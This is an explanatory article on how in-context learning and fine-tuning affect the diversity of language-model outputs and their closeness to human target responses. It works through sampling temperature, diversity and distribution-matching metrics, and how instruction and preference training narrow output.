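# Response diversity and closeness to a target in language models: how in-context learning and fine-tuning differ

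## What in-context learning and fine-tuning do, and what the two scores mean

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and people can then adapt them to a particular job in two main ways. In-context learning puts examples of the job in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples. The two methods can differ in how varied the output is and how close it comes to what people would have written.

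Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer politicians' posts on a social network the way the regular commenters there would. She gives one version of the model a prompt containing five of the commenters' real replies, followed by a new post. She trains another version on several thousand of their replies, then gives it only the new post. She draws a hundred replies from each.

Five example replies in a prompt give the model little information about how the commenters write. They may show that the commenters are brief and annoyed, but not how often they joke or which complaints come up under every post. The model fills in the rest from its earlier training, which covered far more than social media. The hundred replies it generates may therefore be varied but often in tones or on subjects that no commenter there would use. Fine-tuning on several thousand replies gives the model much more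 information. The hundred replies it then generates may be less varied but closer to the real ones, because they repeat a few stock complaints as the commenters do.

The opposite result is just as plausible. If the starting model is a polished chat assistant, five rude examples may barely change its output, and a hundred responses could be near-copies of one courteous reply. Training on the writing of thousands of quarrelsome people could then make the output more varied. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested a case like this with political posts and replies from X, in English and German. They adapted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with each method and scored its output against what the users had written.

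### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. Simplified to four candidate tokens, the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the text.

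This random picking is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can give a different answer each time. If the model instead takes the most probable token at every step, it produces the same text on every run.

Between these lies a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature, written τ, divides the scores before that happens:

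probability of token i = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where uᵢ is the raw score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and τ = 1 gives the probabilities above. At τ = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1 "all" has 0.95. At τ = 10 the four are almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27.

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. A higher setting makes output more varied without adding any information about the commenters, so the extra variety comes from whatever the model already considered possible, including text that makes no sense. A researcher who compares two methods by sampling one at τ = 1 and the other at τ = 0.5 is therefore partly measuring the effect of temperature. Some models also don't let researchers choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8,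 for example, accept only the default and return an error for any other value.

Small uncertainties also add up over a long text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a reply of thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 4%. Two samples of that length will rarely be identical, even when each token is highly probable, but they may still make the same point in the same tone.

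### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The starting model matters as much as what the researcher does to it. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. It continues documents but does not reliably carry out requests. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of similar exercises are common on the web.

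An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. The developer first trains it on instructions paired with good responses, then usually on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and often also on problems with checkable answers. Public chat products run on these models.

Instruction tuning is itself a form of fine-tuning, but when researchers compare in-context learning with "fine-tuning", they normally mean a later step in which the person with the task trains the model on, for example, the commenters' replies. Both methods can start from either a base model or an instruction-tuned one. There are therefore at least four combinations to compare, and a finding about one pair may not hold for another.

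Not everyone can run every arm of the comparison, because many companies restrict access to the base versions of their proprietary models (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *Spectrum Tuning*). Someone who prompts a commercial model is then prompting an assistant, with whatever habits its developer trained into it.

### What each method needs, changes and costs

For in-context learning, the researcher puts a handful of examples in the prompt. Each example typically includes its input, so the politician's post comes before the commenter's reply. She ends the prompt with a new post, and the model writes the reply. This doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets. The examples affect only the computation for that prompt, so she has to send them again if she wants them to affect a new conversation.

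Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two things that examples can do. Examples can only bring out an ability the model already has, such as translating, or they can give it new information that it must use to override its default output, for instance to write in the style of a person it has no other data about. The researchers call this second ability in-context steerability, and imitating the commenters depends on it.

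In-context learning needs no training run, but the examples add to the cost of every request. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, and an input limit of one million tokens per request. If a post and its reply come to 100 tokens, five pairs add less than half a cent to a request. Five thousand pairs would also fit, but they would add about $4. Using only a few examples is therefore customary but no longer necessary, at least with models like this one.

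Fine-tuning uses the same sort of pairs, but usually many more. For each token of a real reply, the training software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, suppose the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08 as the next word after "So long and thanks for". The loss is 0.82 if the real next word is "all" and 2.5 if it is "that". The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over all the examples. A common variant that uses fewer computing resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Münker and colleagues used LoRA.

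In principle, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, pushes the model toward the full spread of answers rather than one best answer. This follows from how the loss works. Suppose that after a certain phrase 60% of the commenters continue one way and 40% another. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 60% and 40%. A model that puts all its probability on the more common continuation does much worse, because its loss on the other 40% is enormous. A real training run has limited data, so it may not get close to this spread.

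Fine-tuning takes work and money mostly at the start, when one has to collect examples, pay for computation, and get access to a model that one may train. Afterwards the prompt can be short. Access has become harder for some commercial models. In its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI asks customers for examples of correct responses, but also says that it is winding the service down and no longer admits new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

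It is easy to compare in-context learning and fine-tuning unfairly by accident. If a study compares a large commercial assistant given five examples with a small open model trained on five thousand, the method, the starting model and the amount of data all differ. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) removed part of this problem in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* by giving both methods the same number of examples, from 3 to 4,000.

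### Response diversity and target alignment

Response diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another, usually over repeated samples for the same prompt. It can be computed from the outputs alone, but it doesn't measure their quality, so a model that emits random letters would score very well. Researchers therefore often also report validity, the share of outputs that meet the prompt's requirements.

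Target alignment is how close the outputs come to a target, in this case the commenters' real replies. The better-known meaning of "alignment" in AI is getting models to avoid harm and act in keeping with human needs and values. Target alignment doesn't measure this, and the two can conflict. If the commenters are abusive, a model with high target alignment will be abusive too. Zhao and colleagues use the word in a third sense, with "in-context alignment" meaning the use of examples in the prompt to make a base model behave like an assistant.

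Closeness to a target can mean two things. Reference match compares single outputs with single reference answers, usually written by people. Distribution match compares the model's whole spread of outputs with the target distribution, which is all the answers people give and how often they give each one.

A survey question shows how far these can come apart. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) includes one from a dataset based on the game show *Family Feud*. Of 100 respondents, 49 answered "magazines", 43 "newspapers", 4 "road signs" and 2 "billboards", which leaves two people with other answers. Imagine four models that answer this question many times over:

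| Imaginary model | Chance that two of its answers are the same | Chance that an answer matches a randomly chosen respondent | Answers per 100 that would have to change to give the respondents' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "magazines" | 100% | 49% | 51 |
| Answers in the respondents' own proportions | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| Gives each of the four answers equally often | 25% | 25% | 44 |
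| Gives the two rare answers as often as people give the two common ones, and the reverse | 43% | 6% | 86 |

The second column measures diversity (lower is more diverse), the third reference match and the fourth distribution match. The model that always answers "magazines" has the best reference match. It scores 49%, compared with 43% for a perfect copy of the public, because always giving the most popular answer maximizes the chance of agreeing with a random person. Selecting models by reference match alone would therefore favor models whose answers vary less than people's do.

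The two forms of target alignment can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. The "magazines" model scores better on reference match, but the model that spreads its answers evenly scores better on distribution match (44 changes against 51). A statement that one method is "more aligned" than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the form of alignment. The answers in the last row are exactly as diverse as the public's but nearly all wrong, so matching the public's diversity is not evidence that the content is right.

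The even spread is the most diverse of the four, but it is more diverse than the public, which is an error when the goal is to simulate the public. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) therefore judge a model's diversity against the target's. They call it mode collapse when the model's responses repeat more often than the target's, and over-dispersion when they repeat less often.

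Researchers can't count identical answers in free text, such as replies to a post, as they can in the survey, so they measure similarity instead. They also often have only one real reply to compare with. Münker and colleagues compare each generated message with the one the user actually posted, which is a reference match. To measure distribution match on the same task, they would need many real replies to each post. That is one reason reference match is the more common score, although it is often less relevant for simulating a whole group.

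### The questions to settle

A common view is that in-context learning produces more diverse but less aligned responses than fine-tuning. The first question is whether this gap remains when both methods use the same starting model, examples and temperature. If it does, possible causes include the starting model's earlier training, the small number of examples in a typical prompt, and the way fine-tuning fits its data.

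The gap can also go in either direction. In the commenters' argument, the direction depends on whether the starting model's own output is broader or narrower than the target.

Which score should count depends partly on the purpose. A polling firm that simulates voters wants to match the voters' spread of opinion, and any variety beyond that is a mistake. A novelist who wants fifty different, usable plot ideas has no target distribution. Someone who needs a single reply drafted in their own style may care only about reference match.

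## How diversity and closeness to a target are measured

An invented survey shows how the main scores behave. Suppose people answer a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and three models each answer it many times. The faithful model gives the three answers in the same proportions as people. The collapsed model always answers A. The scattered model answers A, B and C 20% of the time each, and divides the remaining 40% equally among four answers that no person gives.

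### Counting repeated answers

Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If a model gives answer a with probability q(a), this is

C(q) = Σₐ q(a)²

The sum of squared probabilities is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for the faithful model, 1 for the collapsed model, and 0.16 for the scattered model.

The inverse, 1/C(q), is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of answers, or the number of equally common answers that would give the same collision probability. The faithful model has 2.63 effective answers, the collapsed model 1 and the scattered model 6.25. To compare a model with its target, Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's. This collision ratio is 1 for the faithful model, 2.63 for the collapsed model (mode collapse) and 0.42 for the scattered model (over-dispersion).

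A researcher can estimate the chance that two answers match without knowing the probability of each answer. A sample of 100 answers forms 4,950 pairs, and the share of pairs that match is the estimate. For outputs that are rarely identical, Skobelev and colleagues instead score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 and average the scores, so the result depends on how similarity is measured.

### Variety of wording

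The oldest measures for free text count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

over a set of outputs. Researchers usually trace it to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted to stop chat systems from replying "I don't know" to everything. Longer texts tend to score lower because common words recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a corrected version that divides the number of different n-grams by the number one would expect from random draws.

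Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares an output with a reference answer:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. N is usually 4. For self-BLEU, the researcher scores each output against the model's other outputs and averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. The score depends heavily on N. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced self-BLEU, the text generator SeqGAN scores 0.95 with N = 2 and 0.49 with N = 5.

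Neither measure accounts for whether the text makes sense. A model that generates random words gets a perfect self-BLEU score, as Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*.

They also fail to detect when the same idea is repeated in different words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", which contradict each other. The other includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", and all five of its replies make the same point. Yet the two sets have similar distinct-2 scores. The first scores 1.00 because all 20 of its word pairs are different, and the second scores 0.93 because 14 of its 15 are.

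Tevet and Berant collected hundreds of such sets. They asked crowd workers to write five replies with content as different as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. They then tested how often a single cutoff on each measure correctly classified a set as varied or rephrased. Guessing would be right half of the time. Distinct-n was right 67% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 79% to 90% for a measure that compares meanings and 81% to 95% for ratings by other people.

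They also varied the temperature of a model from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n tracked the temperature more closely than the human ratings did, which suggests that temperature changes wording more than content. The models in that experiment are now very old, but diversity of wording and diversity of meaning still differ in recent ones. Karouzos and colleagues had models from the openly released Olmo 3 family write stories. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, lexical diversity more than tripled, from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell by more than half, from 0.54 to 0.20. Whether the final model counts as more or less diverse than the base model therefore depends on the measure used.

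### Variety of meaning

To compare meanings, researchers convert each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of n outputs:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

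where eᵢ is the embedding of output i. This is the semantic diversity score in the story example. It is also one minus the similarity version of collision probability, if one uses cosine as the similarity, so those two measures always rank models the same way.

D is hard to interpret near the top of its range. If a model alternates evenly among m unrelated answers, D is about 1 − 1/m, so going from 10 answers to 50 raises D only from 0.90 to 0.98.

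*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes an effective number for texts that are similar but not identical. The researcher first fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair of outputs, where each output has similarity 1 with itself. She divides the table by n and computes its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how much of the table each independent pattern of similarity accounts for. The score is

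Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all outputs are the same, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If no two outputs are at all similar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If four outputs form two pairs of duplicates, with no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 and the score is 2. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75.

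An effective number depends on how it is calculated. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports several for the same 73 websites. A Vendi score that gives more weight to common patterns yields an effective number of 12 designs. Sorting the sites into types and then applying 1/C yields 6. With the same types, the exponential of Shannon entropy, which gives rare types more weight, yields 8.

The most thorough comparison of embedding-based measures so far is *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, from October (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, some simulated and some drawn from Wikipedia. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, and how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular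 measure, did much worse on real text than on simulated data, and the researchers advise against it. Averaged over the three tests on real text, the Vendi score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, while graph entropy, which is calculated from a network built from the embeddings, had the highest correlation at 0.88.

That advice may not fully apply to comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned models, where a researcher might have 16 replies to one post instead of 10,000 sentences on 50 topics. Results also depend on the embedding model. With a different one, mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on two of the three tests, and embeddings that represent style could not detect variety of topic.

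### Within one prompt or across prompts

Diversity within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, while diversity across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. Suppose a model has a different fixed reply for each of 100 posts. Within each prompt, its collision probability is 1, the worst possible value. If a researcher pools many replies to all the posts and computes a single collision probability, she gets 0.01 and might conclude that the model is very diverse.

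In the opposite case, a model picks at random from the same ten complaints whatever the post is about. Its replies to any one prompt vary, but the set of replies is nearly the same for every prompt. The "I don't know" problem that Li and colleagues described was also one of low diversity across prompts. Measuring response diversity in the sense used here requires computing the score separately for each prompt and averaging the results, as Tevet and Berant do.

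*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both wording and meaning, so bad output can score well on either kind of measure. One remedy is to count only valid outputs. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute diversity once for all 16 outputs and once for only the correct ones. The difference shows how much of the variety came from mistakes. A simpler score of this kind is yield, the number of distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of samples.

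### Comparing an output with one reference answer

BLEU, in its original use, measures how much of the output's wording occurs in the reference. ROUGE, a family of scores from research on summaries, mostly measures the reverse, how much of the reference's wording occurs in the output. Suppose a commenter wrote "This is a disgrace" and the model wrote "What a shame". The only shared word is "a", which is one of the output's three words and one of the reference's four. The texts share no sequence of two or more words, so BLEU with N = 4 is zero even though they mean almost the same thing.

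BERTScore avoids this problem by comparing embeddings of individual tokens, so "shame" gets credit for its closeness to "disgrace". It pairs each token of the output with the most similar token of the reference, averages these similarities, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. A simpler method is to embed each text as a whole and measure the distance between the two embeddings.

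A higher score against references does not always mean more humanlike text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) adjusted a model's temperature until its BLEU score equaled that of real training text. The resulting sentences were sometimes grammatical but often incoherent. Getting consistently good sentences required lowering the temperature until BLEU, with N = 5, was twice as high as for the real text.

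### Why single-reference scores favor collapse

The invented survey shows why people's own writing can lose. Let p(a) be the share of people who give answer a. If we draw one answer from the model and one reference from the people, the probability that they match is

expected match = Σₐ p(a) × q(a)

For the faithful model this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. The collapsed model gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the scattered model gets 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.20.

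No model can have a higher expected match than the collapsed one. The values q(a) add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of the p(a), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Here the largest is 0.5, which a model reaches only by putting all its weight on A. Every percentage point a model moves from C to A raises its expected match by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.003, no matter how far its answers already are from the people's proportions.

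Like exact matching, BERTScore and embedding similarity favor a model that gives the same output every time. Let q(a) be the probability that the model produces output a, and let s(a) be the average similarity between a and a randomly chosen reference. The model's expected score is Σₐ q(a) × s(a), a weighted average of the s(a) values, so the model can maximize it by always giving the output with the highest s(a). That output may not be the most common answer, because a bland text that resembles many references a little can score higher than one that matches a few of them exactly.

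Using more references per prompt doesn't help either if each output gets credit for matching any of them. With two references, A matches at least one with probability 0.75, B with 0.51 and C with 0.36, so always answering A still scores highest. The same problem affects any score that rates each output separately and then averages the ratings.

Scoring by diversity alone has the opposite bias. The scattered model has the highest effective number, 6.25, because 40% of its answers are ones nobody gives. The faithful model matches the target perfectly but comes first on neither simple score.

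Combining the two scores works only if we weight them correctly. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) adds them as quality + λ × entropy, where quality is the average human rating and λ is the importance of diversity. If we use expected match as the quality score in the survey, the collapsed model scores highest at λ = 0.1, the faithful model at 0.15 and the scattered model at 1. Someone who doesn't already know the target has no obvious way to choose 0.15.

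### Comparing whole distributions

Distribution match avoids this bias because it compares all the probabilities at once. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

It equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to give the people's proportions, which is what the last column of the *Family Feud* table showed. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

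JS(p, q) = ½ Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/m(a))

Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 if one uses logarithms to base 2.

A third approach is to measure how probable the model considers what people wrote. This is the same loss that fine-tuning lowers, −Σₐ p(a) log q(a), but computed on human text that the model was not trained on. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. For the three models, with natural logarithms for the loss, the scores are:

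| Model | Effective number | Expected match | Loss on people's answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.63 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Scattered | 6.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

All three distribution measures rank the faithful model first and the scattered model ahead of the collapsed one. Expected match ranks the scattered model last, the same reversal as in the *Family Feud* example.

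The collapsed model's loss is infinite because it gives B and C zero probability. Real models give every token some probability before any sampling cutoff, so their loss on unexpected human text is large but finite. Skobelev and colleagues prove that low loss also limits how far a model's diversity can be from the target's. But loss describes the model's probabilities, usually at a temperature of 1, not the text it generates at the settings people use. Computing it also requires those probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

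The probability of human text and the probability of the model's own text are different measures. Zhang and colleagues had 146 crowd workers rate sentences across a wide range of model probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, because the most probable sentences were often extremely repetitive.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's loss on human dialogue with its entropy, which is its average loss on its own output. The two should be about equal if the model has learned how people write. In the survey, both are 1.03 for the faithful model. The collapsed model has an entropy of 0 and an infinite loss, and the scattered model has an entropy of 1.89 and a loss of 1.61. However, the two can also be equal when the model doesn't match the human answers. A model that gave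 A, B and C a third of the time each would have 1.10 for both.

### Measures that register both failures

Total variation is higher for both the collapsed and the scattered model than for the faithful one, but it doesn't show whether a model is collapsed or scattered. Researchers also can't compute it directly for free text, a problem that MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) addresses.

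To compute it, a researcher embeds a large sample of human texts and a large sample of model texts, typically thousands of each. She sorts both samples into a few hundred clusters of similar texts and counts how much of each sample is in each cluster. This turns free text into something like a survey with 500 possible answers. Let P be the human proportions and Q the model's. MAUVE compares both with a mixture of the two:

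R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

The divergence of Q from R is large when the model often writes things that people rarely write, and that of P from R is large when people often write things that the model rarely does. MAUVE rescales each divergence so that 1 means no error, plots one against the other for every λ, and reports the area under the curve. A score of 1 means the proportions are identical.

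Web text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a MAUVE score of 0.02 when the model always chose the most probable token and 0.88 with ordinary sampling. It scored 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens. Human raters also preferred nucleus sampling to ordinary sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with ratings of how humanlike the text was, compared with 0.74 for distinct-4 and 0.60 for self-BLEU. This is good evidence that MAUVE can rank models on open-ended text, although the test covered only eight variants of one old model family.

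MAUVE is a single number, so it may not show whether a set of texts is too narrow or partly off target. Le Bronnec and colleagues show this with a reference set of news articles covering world news and sports. One test set has only world news, so it is too narrow. Another adds business and technology, so part of it is off target. The two test sets get almost the same MAUVE score.

Le Bronnec and colleagues report two numbers instead, which they adapted from research on image generation:

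precision = share of the model's output that falls where human texts are

recall = share of human texts that fall where the model's output is

To find where human texts lie, they embed about 4,000 of them and draw a ball around each one that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbor. An output counts toward precision if it lies inside any of these balls. A human text counts toward recall if it lies inside any ball drawn the same way around the outputs. In their tests, the scores became stable at about 3,000 samples, many more than most people would draw for a single prompt. On a set of generated biographies, precision rose with ratings of quality and recall rose with ratings of diversity, but the ratings came from GPT-3.5, not from people.

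Precision and recall are defined by which texts can occur, not by how often they do, so a model that gives A, B and C equally often would have perfect scores on both. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pair of measures that take frequency into account. They start from the Wasserstein distance W, the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth in the space of embeddings, each movement counts as the amount of earth moved times the distance.

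Their method splits this cost in two. The first part, W₀, is the cost of moving each of the model's texts to the nearest human text, even if some human texts then get nothing. The second part is the extra cost of making the proportions right as well. With κ as the average distance between two random human texts, the measures are

fidelity = exp(−W₀ / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − W₀) / κ)

and their product is exp(−W/κ), a score for the overall match. In the survey, if the distance between any two different answers is 1, W equals total variation and κ is 0.62. That gives:

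| Model | Precision | Recall | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Scattered | 0.60 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

Both pairs distinguish the collapsed model from the scattered one, but only the newer pair detects the wrong proportions in the last row. The diversity score measures how well a model covers the target in the right proportions. The last model therefore gets a lower diversity score than the faithful model, even though it is more varied than people, with 3 effective answers against 2.63.

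Wang and colleagues first tested the measures on text with known topics. They made ten collections of academic papers or Wikipedia articles, each with ten topics, and compared subsets of one to ten topics with all ten. Diversity rose with the number of topics in every collection, while fidelity stayed nearly constant. When they replaced topics with unrelated ones, fidelity fell, as expected. Precision and recall gave similar results in practice on the Wikipedia collections, because their nearest-neighbor estimates respond somewhat to frequency.

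The second test was whether the scores predict a model's accuracy after fine-tuning. The researchers made seven sets of math word problems by having a model rewrite problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school exercises. They based the narrowest set on 0.1% of the original problems and the broadest on 10%, and kept the sets about equal in size. Then they fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each set and tested it on new problems. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with diversity and −0.67 with fidelity, but the correlation with fidelity was not statistically significant.

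This is encouraging for the diversity measure, but it doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant. The researchers built the seven sets to differ in diversity but be about equally faithful, so fidelity varied too little to predict much. They also scored training data, and accuracy on math problems is a different goal from imitating the spread of people's answers.

Researchers usually compute MAUVE and both pairs of measures on texts pooled from many prompts, because the measures need thousands of samples and there is seldom more than one human answer per prompt. A model that always gives the same humanlike reply to a given prompt could therefore score very well despite having no response diversity. To detect this collapse, researchers also have to sample each prompt repeatedly and measure the diversity among its responses.

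## How the starting model's earlier training sets both scores

The starting model already gives every possible reply some probability. In-context learning and fine-tuning both shift those probabilities, so the result depends on their starting values. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", and a researcher's examples triple the odds of "no" in whichever model she uses. If the starting model answers "no" 10% of the time, the examples raise that to 25%, and its answers become more varied and closer to people's. If it starts at 60%, the same examples raise that to 82%, and its answers become less varied and further from people's.

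Real prompts and training runs don't shift the odds this neatly. But a public chat assistant used as the starting model has already been through instruction tuning, which usually concentrates its probability on fewer kinds of reply.

### Why instruction tuning concentrates probability

Supervised fine-tuning, normally the first stage, pushes a model to match the range of answers in its training data. If those answers come from one model, or from a few writers who follow the same style guide, that range is narrow. For example, if every training answer to a request for advice opens with sympathy and then gives a list, a model that fits the data perfectly will always do the same.

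Preference training adds a different pressure. People, or another model, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the classic version, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage and π the model after it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses, so it grows as the model moves away from where it started. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. The best possible model under this objective, called the optimal policy, is

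π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a model starts with the spread from the invented survey, and the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0.5:

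| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 2.63 |
| After, with β = 1 | 57.7% | 28.3% | 14.0% | 2.31 |
| After, with β = 0.1 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 1.17 |

With a weak penalty, a mild preference for A nearly eliminates the alternatives. But if two answers have the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Reward training would therefore preserve variety among equally good answers, if raters scored them equally.

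Answers that are equally good in substance may not receive equal rewards, because people may prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α × log π₀(y | x), which is higher for more typical responses. The formula then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β and people consider the answers equally good in substance, A rises from 50% to 66% and C falls from 20% to 11%. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on these three answers.

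Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum but trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with three other preference-training methods. They started from a version of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and drew 16 responses per prompt. Every method reduced diversity of meaning except ORPO, which continues supervised fine-tuning alongside preference training. But the four methods differed little on the researchers' overall diversity score, which averages diversity of meaning with two other measures, one of them based on wording.

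The narrowing may begin with the opening words. Yang (2026) writes in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that assistant training sharply concentrates probability early in the output. Since each token depends on the ones before it, a model that nearly always opens the same way has fewer ways to continue.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their diversity

Most developers don't release their models from between these stages, so outsiders can't see which stage did what. Olmo 3 is an exception, and Karouzos and colleagues used it to trace diversity through three lines of training that begin with the same base model of 7 billion parameters:

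- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the Think model that had finished its own supervised stage, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
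- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for good results.

The researchers tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code, stories and questions about contested values. They used the same temperature, 0.6, for all of them and drew 16 outputs per prompt. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

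| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the loss of diversity. The Instruct row is harder to read because its first figure compares the model with the base model, not with the Think model it started from. That Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and supervised fine-tuning on the broader data raised this to 62%. DPO then caused the largest loss of diversity in the Instruct line.

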